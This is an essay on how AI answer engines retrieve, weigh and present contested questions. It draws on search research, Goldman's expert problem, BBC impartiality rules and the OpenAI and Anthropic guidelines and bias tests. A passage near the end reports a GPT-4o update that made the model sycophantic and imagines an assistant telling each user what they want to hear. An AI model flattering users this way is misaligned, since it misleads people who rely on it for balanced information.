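# How an AI assistant should present contested questions when its answer replaces search results

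## What changes when a written answer replaces a list of links

An answer engine is a system that takes a question in ordinary language, searches the web and writes one answer with citations. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) uses much the same definition and studies Perplexity, OpenAI's search product and Google's Gemini. Earlier search engines returned a ranked list of pages, and a person who wanted an answer opened a few and compared them. For most questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, the change only saves the reader time. But when a question is contested, meaning that sources or informed people give incompatible answers, comparing pages was most of the reader's work. The answer engine now does that comparison for the reader, and people disagree about how it should.

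Google has several answer engines. An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above its ordinary results, whether or not the user wanted one. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Mode as a separate tab in Google search that returns prose with supporting links instead of a ranked list, and accepts follow-up questions. Google's Gemini app is a chat assistant, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, and both can search the web before they reply.

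### How many people use them

AI Overviews have the largest audience, which Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) put at more than a billion people in March 2025. By May 2026 they had over 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, a year after its launch, had more than 1 billion, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *I/O 2026* (2026). Google then combined the two into a single search experience, Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The Gemini app reached 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's count in Velasco's *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim* (2026).

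These numbers shouldn't be added together, because many people use more than one of the products and a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. What makes someone a user also differs between products. A person can be counted in the 2.5 billion after searching on Google and scrolling past the summary. Many ChatGPT users want help with an email or a piece of code and never have it search the web.

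OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. Southern explains in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (2026) that the company counts every question for which ChatGPT searches the web. The count leaves out plain writing and coding requests, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison with Google, and Southern notes that traffic data show something different. The ratio also doesn't compare written answers with lists of links, because many Google searches now bring up an AI Overview too.

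None of these figures shows how many of the questions are contested, but the way people phrase them gives a hint. The most common first words in AI Mode queries are "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can", according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode hits 1 billion users*. A question that opens with "is" or "can" usually calls for a yes or a no, whereas the old keyword search "fasting diabetes" didn't request a verdict and returned a list of links without one.

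### From question to answer, step by step

Suppose a person asks, "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" The usual method of answering is called retrieval-augmented generation. The system fetches text from the web, and a language model then uses that text to write an answer. A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time.

The software first determines whether to write an answer at all. Google said in 2025 that AI Overviews appear when its systems predict they will add something to the ordinary results and when confidence in their quality is high. The company tries not to show them for highly sensitive topics, and searches about breaking news may return only links. AI Mode answers far more questions, but it also falls back on links when confidence is low. Repeating a search can change the outcome. Sielinski cites work by Hu and colleagues, who repeated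 queries and found a 33% rate of inconsistency in whether an AI Overview appeared.

**Rewriting the question.** The system turns the question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's AI Mode runs these searches at the same time, across subtopics and data sources such as the company's own database of facts. Some AI Overviews also use the technique, according to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*. For the fasting question, the searches might cover blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, weight loss, the danger of low blood sugar in people who take insulin, and advice for Ramadan, but they might miss the last two. By choosing the searches, the system settles what the question is about. With a list of links, the reader did this by typing some words, looking at the results and trying others.

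The user's wording still matters a good deal. Google warns that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different answers, and points out that ordinary search has the same weakness. The effect can build up in a conversation, because AI Mode carries the context of earlier questions into later ones. It may run different searches for someone who has spent five minutes asking about the benefits of fasting than for someone who starts with the risks.

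**Retrieving pages.** Each search returns candidate pages, which ranking software puts in order. Google uses its long-standing ranking systems and sets a higher bar for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information does real damage. These would include diabetes. This step changes less than the others, since Google has always chosen which page comes first. But readers used to choose which results to open, so a sceptic could skip the first three and read the ninth. If an answer engine doesn't fetch the ninth page, it can't include that page's contents in the answer. However, Google claims that AI Mode finds more supporting pages, and more varied ones, than was possible before, and few people ever opened a dozen results themselves.

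**Selecting passages.** An answer can use only a sentence or two from a page that may run to thousands of words. Typically, the system cuts pages into short passages, scores each one for how well it matches the search, and gives the best to the language model. Google describes its own version only in general terms, as showing information that top web results support. On the fasting question, this selection can leave out an important caveat. The summary of a medical trial may mention that blood sugar fell, while a paragraph near the end explains that a third of the participants dropped out. A search for whether fasting is "beneficial" is more likely to match the summary. People who open the page can also skim past the caveat, but it is there for them to see, along with the date, the author's name and any advertisements.

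The model now writes the answer, so it must choose which view goes first, how many lines each one gets, whether a study "shows" or "suggests" something, and whether to open with "yes". Google's policy is that AI Mode should be as objective and neutral as possible and should avoid responses that a reader could take as siding with one party on a disputed topic. Google lists two ways this can go wrong. The answer may lean toward one view if the great majority of web content does. The system may also treat two things as equivalent when they are not, in trying to be even-handed.

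Google also says it trains the model by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the retrieved material. This should reduce fabrication, but it does little for balance. The reward, as Google describes it, applies to individual statements, and accurate, well-supported statements can still give a lopsided picture together. For example, an answer could list four real benefits of fasting and leave out the risks without saying anything false.

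Last, the system attaches citations to the text. Sielinski defines a citation as a web address that the platform "identifies as a source supporting the response content". A citation therefore shows that the platform has matched a page to the answer, but the page may not support it. The system also chooses which statements need a source and which of several similar pages to cite. Readers of a list of links didn't have this problem, because they found each claim on the page that made it.

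The same question can produce different answers with different sources, because language models choose words with some randomness and the retrieval software may fetch different pages each time. Sielinski, who works for a company called IQRush, measured how much the sources vary. He sent 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to three answer engines, once a day for nine days and also in a series ten minutes apart, and calculated each website's share of all citations. In one sample of answers about running gear from OpenAI's engine, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of citations and Runner's World 6%. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible ranges were about 5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%, so the order could easily have been reversed. The cited pages themselves had hardly changed, and Sielinski attributes most of the variation to the engines.

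The randomness comes from how the engine works, not from the topic, so it can affect questions about politics or medicine as well as shopping questions, where a swap between two websites that review running gear harms nobody. Two people who ask the fasting question on the same afternoon may get answers that rest on different studies, and neither will know it. The randomness also makes a single screenshot of a good or bad answer weak evidence of how an engine behaves.

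### Why sources disagree

How an answer should treat a disagreement depends on the kind of disagreement. Four kinds matter here, and they are broadly similar to the categories in a test set called CONFLICTS.

Some disagreements concern a fact that a number of people deny, even though the evidence has settled it and further inquiry has no realistic chance of changing the result. Their denial is a separate fact, which may be well worth reporting.

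An open empirical question is one that evidence could settle but has not yet. The studies may be few, short or conflicting, and competent researchers who have read all of them still reach different conclusions.

People in a dispute about values could agree on every relevant fact and still give different answers, because they care about different things or rank the same things differently. More research may narrow such a dispute but cannot settle it.

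In the last kind, the sources only appear to conflict, as some of the figures above do. In May 2026 Pichai said the Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users; in July he said 950 million, and by October Google was reporting a billion. A system that retrieved all three pages and ignored the dates would mistake growth for disagreement. Similarly, the question of how many people use Google's AI search has two correct answers for May, over 2.5 billion for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode, because it doesn't specify the product. The system can resolve the first case by checking the dates and the second by asking which product the user means.

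With a list of links, readers decided for themselves, often badly, whether a disagreement was about a settled fact, an open factual question or values. An answer engine has to make that decision to write anything, and it seldom states the result. If it treats a settled fact as open, it creates false balance, presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. If it treats an open question as settled, it can give a patient false confidence about a treatment. If it treats a dispute about values as one about facts, its answer will include somebody's moral premise without saying whose.

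### Three test questions and three views

Three questions will serve as tests.

The question "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" has a settled answer but is politically disputed. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, the courts rejected the challenges, and Congress certified the result. Donald Trump and many of his supporters have denied it ever since. The web also holds many pages from the first days of November 2020, when the count was unfinished and no one could yet name the winner. A careless system could mistake the difference between those pages and later ones for a real disagreement.

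The evidence has not settled the fasting question. Trials in people with type 2 diabetes have found weight loss and lower blood sugar, but many were short, and it is unclear how much fasting improves on an ordinary diet with the same number of calories. Skipping meals can also be dangerous for people who take insulin. Specifying the patients and the type of fasting therefore resolves some of the disagreement between sources, but not all of it.

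The question "Should meat consumption be restricted to reduce global warming?" mixes facts and values. Cattle give off methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and scientists can estimate how much a given cut in beef consumption would reduce emissions. Whether a government may steer what people eat, and what it would owe farmers who lost their livelihoods, are questions about values. "Restricted" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a tax, a ration or smaller portions in school canteens.

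There are three main views on what an answer engine should do with contested questions. The first is that it should show readers the sources and let them judge. The second is that it should set out the main positions fairly and take no side. The third is that it should say where the evidence points, and how strongly.

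## The case for showing sources and leaving the judgement to the reader

The first view comes from people who study search engines, and it is older than ChatGPT. By 2020, Google had for some years been printing short answers above its results, often a sentence or two taken from one page. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) describes how search engines started out by compiling the sources that matched a query and gradually turned into a kind of "oracle machinery" that recommends one source or simply answers. Users appear to like this convenience, but the three computer scientists thought it had greater drawbacks than it seems to, both for users and for the people who build search engines. They called this tradeoff the dilemma of the direct answer.

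A user who accepts the answer saves roughly ten minutes of reading but loses the chance to notice that one source contradicts another. Developers face a similar tradeoff. An engine that withholds answers may lose users to one that provides them, but an engine that provides them becomes responsible for a judgement its users used to make. These tradeoffs matter most for contested questions, such as the one about fasting.

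### The proposal to replace the list

A year later, four researchers at Google proposed to do away with the list of search results. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) wrote that people with a question would like to ask an expert, but a search engine gives them references instead. They saw ranking as a symptom of this problem. A system ranks because it is offering several possible answers, and sorting through them puts a "rather significant cognitive burden" on the user. In their proposal, a single model trained on the collection of documents would take over indexing, retrieval and ranking, and would write an answer with references. They added that this was a research proposal and not a plan for any Google product.

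Their main example, a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine, is close to the fasting question. A specialised search engine returns relevant documents with a snippet from each. A language model of that time writes a fluent paragraph without showing where the information came from or how complete it is. The system they wanted would set out the evidence for benefits and for risks, with sources. Metzler and colleagues listed five qualities of a good response: it draws on authoritative sources, shows where its information comes from, avoids the social biases in the model's training data, includes diverse perspectives and uses words the reader understands. On controversial topics, it should cover both sides "in a fair and balanced way".

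Today's answer engines still use an index, since they fetch pages before they write. But the answers they display are very similar to what the four researchers described.

### What Shah and Bender want to keep

The fullest reply came from Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both at the University of Washington. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) say they want "tools that help users find and make sense of information", and object to tools that claim to do all of it for them. They argue that getting people to relevant information as fast as possible is not the most important goal of a search system.

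Part of their criticism was technical and is now out of date. They said that language models only produce plausible strings of words and cannot reason, and that a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances in technology" to stand in for a human information specialist. Most of those advances have since happened. The rest of their criticism would apply even if every answer were accurate.

A tenant who searches "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" will find pages from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list shows the tenant these sources, while a paragraph that blends them, with a link or two at the end, hides how many kinds there are and which kind each claim comes from. Shah and Bender write that a person looking at a list can at least ask where the results come from, what else the engine found and what it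 never indexed. A single answer in a neutral voice offers few "toe-holds" for such questions.

The meaning of a claim can also depend on the text around it. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (Shah and Bender, 2024) recounts a case from October 2021, when Google displayed medical advice on what to do after someone has a seizure. The advice came from a University of Utah page that listed the same items under the words "Do not:", which Google's extract left out. Anyone who opened the page would have seen the warning.

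**Learning by comparing.** People often begin a search without knowing what to ask. Someone buying a mattress may not know what one should cost or which features matter, and learns this by comparing several. A person who asks for the best mattress and gets a single name skips that step and in effect accepts someone else's criteria. Shah and Bender therefore defend some "friction", a small effort that lets people understand the process, question it, and refine or withdraw their original question. A patient who searches for the benefits of fasting and keeps finding pages about insulin may realise that a different question would be more useful.

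Shah and Bender ask that a search system support all sixteen search strategies described by the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, and the moves from one to another, since people switch between them within minutes. The strategies combine four two-way choices: whether the person searches for a known thing or scans, wants to select something or to learn, can specify the target or will only recognise it on sight, and wants the information itself or a description of what exists. A written answer suits someone who knows exactly what she wants, but it does much less for someone scanning to find out what there is.

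Shah and Bender also complained that Metzler and colleagues gave no evidence that anybody had asked for such a system. That point is weaker now that answer engines have billions of users, even if many of them saw an AI Overview without asking for it. They also report a survey of more than 1,300 online workers in which 61% could not imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. But the dilemma is only that people who want speed can still lose something by getting it.

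The two authors call the results page as it was in 2022 "clearly insufficient", because people who spread misinformation can manipulate the ranking and appear beside credible sources. They would also be dissatisfied with an answer that flags a controversy and links to both sides, since knowing that two positions exist doesn't tell a reader how much support each has. In their view, a system that answers questions has a journalist's duty to avoid false balance. They accept direct answers for some simple lookups. They also concede that showing the source documents beside a summary lowers the risk of misleading people, though they expect an appealing summary to discourage readers from opening the documents.

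### Can a layperson judge between experts?

The main objection is that comparing sources helps only a reader who can tell which source is right. A patient with no medical training who reads two doctors' opposing opinions on fasting may end up no better informed and more worried. The philosopher John Hardwig even argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considered the hardest form of the problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion of her own on the subject that she trusts. Much of what the experts say is also "esoteric", meaning that she can't tell whether it is true. Goldman thought she could still gather evidence about the experts themselves, and he listed five kinds. The table compares each kind with what a reader sees on a results page and in a written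 answer.

| Goldman's evidence | On a results page | In a written answer with citations |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, including their replies to each other | Fragments in the snippets, with the full text a click away | Possibly side by side, but in the engine's words |
| Agreement from other experts | Several results that lean one way, with no sign of who copied whom | A phrase such as "most studies", with no visible count |
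| Appraisals by others, including credentials | The name of the website and sometimes the author | Behind the citation, unless the text names the author |
| Interests and biases | A name that may give away a seller or a lobby group | Absent, unless the engine mentions them |
| Track record | Only what the reader remembers about the source | The same, if the reader notices the source at all |

The results page is most helpful for judging credentials and interests, since it puts names first. Goldman says that interests are among the easier things for an outsider to find out, and that they can matter a great deal. He cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a list of links wouldn't show who paid for a trial, so the reader would have to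 open the report and find the funding statement.

A list of search results is less useful for comparing arguments than its defenders suggest. Goldman thought a novice could learn something by watching two experts debate, because an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than one who never manages to. But two pages in a list of results rarely answer each other. A written answer could put each expert's points next to the other's replies, but by describing both in the same even prose, it may also hide that one of them had no reply.

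Agreement is where readers most easily go wrong, and Goldman uses some probability to show why. Let H be a claim, such as that fasting lowers blood sugar more than an ordinary diet does. Let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing it. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on how much likelier it is when H is true than when H is false. That ratio is a product of two parts:

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

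The first part is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. Suppose X would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. The first part is then 0.8 divided by 0.4, which is 2, and a reader who began at even odds should now give the claim a two in three chance of being true. If Y is a blogger who repeats X nine times out of ten, whether or not the claim is true, the second part is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so the reader should stay at two in three. If Y instead ran a separate trial and would agree with X at the same 80% and 40% rates, the second part is also 2, the product is 4, and the reader should go to four in five. Y's agreement is evidence for the claim only to the extent that Y would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle and says that Goldman's formal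 argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

If Goldman is right, ten results about fasting that all rest on one press release provide about as much evidence as one result, but the results page still shows ten. A reader who opens them may notice that they link to the same trial. An answer engine that has fetched all ten could also detect this and include it in the answer, so for this kind of evidence a good written answer could be more useful than the list.

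Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130 today, but anyone in the right town on the day will be able to. Someone who is repeatedly right in this way must know something about the subject. Neither format displays such a record. Goldman called the novice's prospects "decidedly mixed".

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He argues that applying the five criteria in a live dispute itself takes expertise. A well-coached industry spokesman can out-argue an honest scientist. Opponents of a consensus call it groupthink, and an outsider can't tell how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. Both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of being swayed by money. Levy still sees a use for the criteria. People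 use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works well if their trust was well placed to begin with.

A patient can use a list of sources to find a name she already trusts and follow it to others, whether that name belongs to her hospital or to a man selling fasting plans. I find this hard to answer on behalf of the view that an assistant should show sources and leave the judgement to the reader.

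### What the fasting and meat questions would look like

Goldman ended by asking what kinds of intermediary could help novices to trust experts for good reasons. Holders of the first view can offer a better list. In a table of what different searches need, Shah and Bender ask for relevant and diverse items "with disclosure about their characteristics", which is close to a description of an annotated list. For the fasting question, four invented entries might read:

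- Treatment guideline from a national diabetes association. A panel of doctors wrote it and reviews it every year. Covers type 1 and type 2 diabetes.
- Report of a trial in a medical journal. Sixty adults with type 2 diabetes, twelve weeks, none on insulin. A university paid for it.
- Hospital advice page for people who take insulin and want to fast during Ramadan.
- Article by a company that sells a fasting app. Its evidence is the trial above.

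The list includes no verdict on whether fasting is beneficial, but a reader can see from it that the app company has something to sell, that its article adds no evidence beyond the trial's, and that the trial excluded people on insulin. A plain results page would have shown only the four titles and perhaps a line from each.

There are other options between a bare list and a written answer. The engine could group results by type of source, quote each page's conclusion, or put a short summary below the sources instead of above them. All of these involve some judgement. A person or model has to choose which details to include, such as a study's funding but not its author's nationality. The wording also matters, since "sixty adults" leaves more to the reader than "a small trial" would. An annotation is easier to check than a synthesised paragraph because it describes a single page, which is all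 the reader has to open.

For the meat question, the engine might sort its sources by what they address: estimates of methane from cattle, studies of how a tax changes what people buy, and arguments about whether governments should influence diets at all. The last heading might list a farmers' union, an environmental group and a philosopher, each by name. The case for leaving the judgement to the reader is strongest under this heading. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs in a field and few false ones, and the novice he describes is trying to find out which of two people has the truth. The reader is much less of a novice about what a government owes a farmer who loses his livelihood, and an engine that decided this for her would be supplying a moral premise.

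The question of who won the 2020 election is a case against leaving the judgement to the reader, because the answer is known and can be looked up. A reader shown a page from 4 November 2020 beside one about the certified result has to reconcile them to find it. Labelling the pages with their dates would help, and so would naming the winner.

### What the view takes for granted

The case for leaving the judgement to the reader assumes that the list offers a fair range of sources. But a search engine selects those sources, and the order of the results affects what people read. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) call search engines "information gatekeepers" rather than merely neutral tools.

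The view also assumes that a person or organisation stands behind each page. The name of a source is informative because a hospital or a newspaper has a reputation to lose. Potthast (2026), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, warns that retrieval systems will increasingly find pages written by language models, and reports that language models favour such pages over authentic ones. Ordinary search results also contain generated material. Shah and Bender recount that in August 2023 Bender shared a picture of a baby peacock, learned from friends that it was fake, and searched for a real one. The fake and others like it were prominent in Google's image results. Comparing sources would not have helped someone who didn't already suspect the pictures.

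Readers must have time to compare sources, be willing to open pages, and know enough to use what they find. Those who most need help may be the least able to do this. Shah and Bender describe an experiment with 89 adults in which some had a conversational agent to guide their health searches and others had only an ordinary search engine. One task was to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria. Among people with low health literacy, 33% succeeded with the agent and none succeeded without it. Because the agent's role was to guide people's queries, the result is stronger evidence against leaving such readers alone with a search engine than against showing them sources.

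## The case for setting out the main positions and taking no side

A patient who can't make sense of a dozen pages about fasting may still want to make up her own mind. An answer engine can help her by comparing the sources, describing the main positions and giving the best reasons for each, without choosing between them. Reporters have long worked this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, want their models to do much the same when someone asks about a moral or political dispute.

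The main argument is that a slant in one widely used answer engine can sway many people in the same direction. A newspaper that endorses a candidate mostly reaches people who chose that newspaper, and its rivals endorse somebody else. An answer engine with a billion users has few rivals of its size. Suppose ten million voters ask one engine about a referendum, and its slant persuades one in a hundred of them to switch sides. If all 100,000 switch in the same direction, the margin moves by 200,000 votes. A hundred columnists with the same total influence would disagree with each other, so their effects would partly cancel out. The engine's slant could be unintentional, coming from the training data or from the pages it fetches. Random variation would make individual answers differ, but the slant would remain on average.

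If an assistant took sides, its developer would also be persuading users, though no voter gave the company the job of judging moral questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if the company trained its models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

An answer should take no side, and readers from every camp should recognise their own view in it. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test. eWeek's article *Anthropic* explains this as describing a political view so accurately that the people who hold it would agree with the description. A farmer who reads that farmers oppose a meat tax "because they fear for their profits" may feel that an opponent wrote it. He is more likely to feel understood if the answer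 mentions that his land is too steep and wet for crops.

### What "due" adds to impartiality

An agreement that accompanies the Charter of the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, requires "due impartiality" on controversial subjects, in news and in other programmes about public policy or political and industrial disputes. The BBC extends this duty to everything it makes, according to *Section 04 Impartiality*, from an older edition of its guidelines. That section defines "due" as "adequate and appropriate to the output", which depends on the subject, the type of content, what the audience is likely to expect and how the programme was signposted.

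The BBC requires "due impartiality", and the word "due" means that editors have to judge how much balance each item needs. Without it, impartiality could mean equal time for every side on every subject. A report on a rail strike should include both the union and the employer. A report that Joe Biden won the 2020 election doesn't need an opposing view, although a programme about why so many Republicans denied it should let some of them explain. The BBC can also show a film that argues one side if it introduces the film as a campaigner's personal view, because viewers then know whose view they are hearing.

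The same test works for questions to an answer engine. Someone who types "give me the best arguments for a meat tax" expects a one-sided answer because she asked for one, but someone who types "should there be a meat tax?" has made no such request.

In a more recent wording, the BBC describes impartiality as reflecting all relevant strands of public debate and "challenging them with consistent rigour". This requires more than describing each position fairly. An interviewer who lets two guests recite their talking points has treated them equally but hasn't challenged either. An answer engine could meet the standard by giving the main reason for each position and the main difficulty with it.

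Impartiality can conflict with accuracy, and the BBC's latest guidelines, in force since September 2025, put the section on impartiality first. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* presents impartiality as the corporation's top priority. The order of the sections doesn't allow a reporter to air a falsehood for the sake of balance, but anyone who adopted the guidelines for an answer engine would need to decide which principle to put first when the two conflict.

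American journalists have no equivalent legal duty in print or online. Their best-known standard is the voluntary code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) lists the code's four headings as "Seek Truth and Report It", "Minimize Harm", "Act Independently" and "Be Accountable and Transparent". None of them mentions balance. The code asks journalists to identify their sources clearly, label advocacy as advocacy, and support an open exchange of views, including views they find repugnant. A reporter can follow all of these requests and still conclude that one side is right.

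The SPJ is revising the code for the first time since 2014, partly because of AI. Its ethics committee aimed to send recommendations to the board by the end of 2026, and members would vote on any changes the board approved, according to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics* (2025).

### How attribution works

Reporters stay out of a dispute mainly by attributing claims. A reporter who writes "Fasting reverses diabetes" is vouching for the medical claim. If the sentence is instead "Dr Lee, who sells a fasting plan, says that fasting reverses diabetes", the reporter vouches only for the fact that Dr Lee said it, and readers also get a name to look up and a reason for caution.

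Attribution is easy to weaken. "Some experts say" names nobody the reader can check. The choice of verb can also favor one side, since "points out" implies that the speaker is right and "claims" hints that she may not be. Uneven attribution is harder to notice. If an answer states a policy's advantages as facts but attributes each drawback to "critics", the advantages look more certain.

Even a careful company can present two sides unevenly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer states in the assistant's own voice that higher taxes can bring in significant revenue, but attributes the worry that they discourage investment to what "opponents suggest". It names no one on either side. OpenAI offers this as a good answer, and it does cover both sides, but an opponent of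 the tax might notice that the two claims are treated differently.

Attribution also leaves open whether the claim is true, so the layperson's problem of choosing between two experts remains.

### Bing's two boxes

In December 2017, years before language models wrote the answers, Microsoft's Bing began to show competing perspectives on some questions. Search Engine Land's example was "Is kale good for you?", for which Bing showed material from two sources side by side.

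Mir Rosenberg, who worked on the feature, explained the idea on the Bing blog a few weeks later. After feeling dizzy in a hot yoga class, Rosenberg searched Bing to find out whether hot yoga was good for you, and it displayed a passage about the "countless benefits". A search for whether hot yoga was bad for you brought up a passage about its dangers. Each result confirmed the assumption in the wording of the search. Rosenberg thought people shouldn't need to search twice to see the other side, and might not know to do so.

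Bing's software first judged whether a question had several valid perspectives. It then collected passages from many websites, favouring reputable ones, and a neural network grouped them by similarity and by whether they were positive or negative about the subject. Finally, the software ranked the passages in each group and displayed the best from each. Positive and negative passages were hard to tell apart. Existing programs classed a passage praising coffee for helping people burn fat as negative because it contained the words "burn" and "fat".

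Jordi Ribas, the head of Bing, gave a similar account on Microsoft's British news site. He said that some authoritative results on whether coffee is good for you are positive and others are negative, and that a search engine should be comprehensive and objective.

Bing quoted its sources separately, so readers could see whose words they were reading. But a positive passage and a negative one don't always disagree. Coffee can both speed up the metabolism and keep people awake, and a person who sees those claims in opposing boxes may mistake them for a dispute. The procedure, as Rosenberg describes it, also has no step that compares the strength of the two groups of passages, so a view found on a handful of respectable sites could get as large a box as one found on hundreds. With only two boxes, the format can't show a third position.

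### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The *Model Spec* treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, OpenAI wants its assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the assistant should clearly say are wrong. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should reply that of course they should.

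Where a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI tells the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is a version of due weight, but it combines two measures that can conflict. If half the public accepts a claim that almost no researchers accept, the assistant has one reason to give the claim half the answer and another to give it a sentence, and the rule doesn't rank the two measures.

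OpenAI says the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and it counts selective emphasis and the omission of some viewpoints as steering. Objectivity is only a default, so a user can ask for the case that cities should ban tall buildings and get it without a rebuttal. The default changes only on an explicit instruction, so that a model doesn't drift towards a user's opinions because of the tone of the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

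These quotations come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on questions with a false or unsupported premise, but list no change to the rule about taking sides.

Anthropic relies less on rules. It says that most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is about factors and priorities for Claude to weigh in reaching an overall judgement. One principle in the document is that Claude should give different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", in the words of Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to do this by rewarding suitable responses, and repeats the principle in the instructions that accompany every conversation on its website. Fortune (2025) reports that those instructions tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions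 and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms.

Equal depth and attention in proportion to evidence are different standards, though they lead to the same answer on a question that divides a country evenly. If nine economists in ten reject a tariff that one large party supports, equal depth gives the tariff's supporters about half the answer, while proportionate attention gives them less. Anthropic's principle covers political viewpoints, not every claim of fact, but many political disputes contain claims of fact.

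The public seems to like the general idea. OpenAI compared people's preferences between responses with the rankings of a model that applied the *Model Spec*, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People may support objectivity in general but disagree about what it requires on a political topic.

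Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. An outside study, *SpecEval* (2025), also found significant gaps, and cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with the user. A sycophantic assistant might tell a farmer that meat taxes are unjust and tell an activist that they are overdue. Its answers could look balanced on average even though neither person got a balanced answer.

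### How the companies measure even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of even-handedness that uses pairs of prompts approaching the same topic from opposite sides. One prompt might ask the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, while the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek, and AI models grade the responses. The main score depends on whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic also measures how well the responses deal with opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

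With pairing, the grader only has to compare two responses, so it doesn't need a description of a perfect answer about health insurance.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores for political even-handedness of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, about 95% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, so its scores had hardly changed, though they had little room to rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still included a section on political even-handedness.

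The test measures symmetry, and a model can be symmetrical and wrong. One that wrote two equally polished essays, for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, would get a perfect score for that pair. The test also relies on requests to argue a side, whereas most people with a contested question just ask it. It covers American politics in single-turn exchanges, so it can't detect a model that changes its answer after ten minutes of pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. It published the method and data, which lets others repeat or change the test.

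OpenAI had described its own test a month earlier, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one begins by declaring that the country is being invaded. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

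- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's charged language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The grader then gives the response a score from 0 (best) to 1. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with the strongest effect from charged liberal questions. When a response was biased, the model was usually voicing an opinion, covering one side or matching the user's anger, and rarely refusing to answer.

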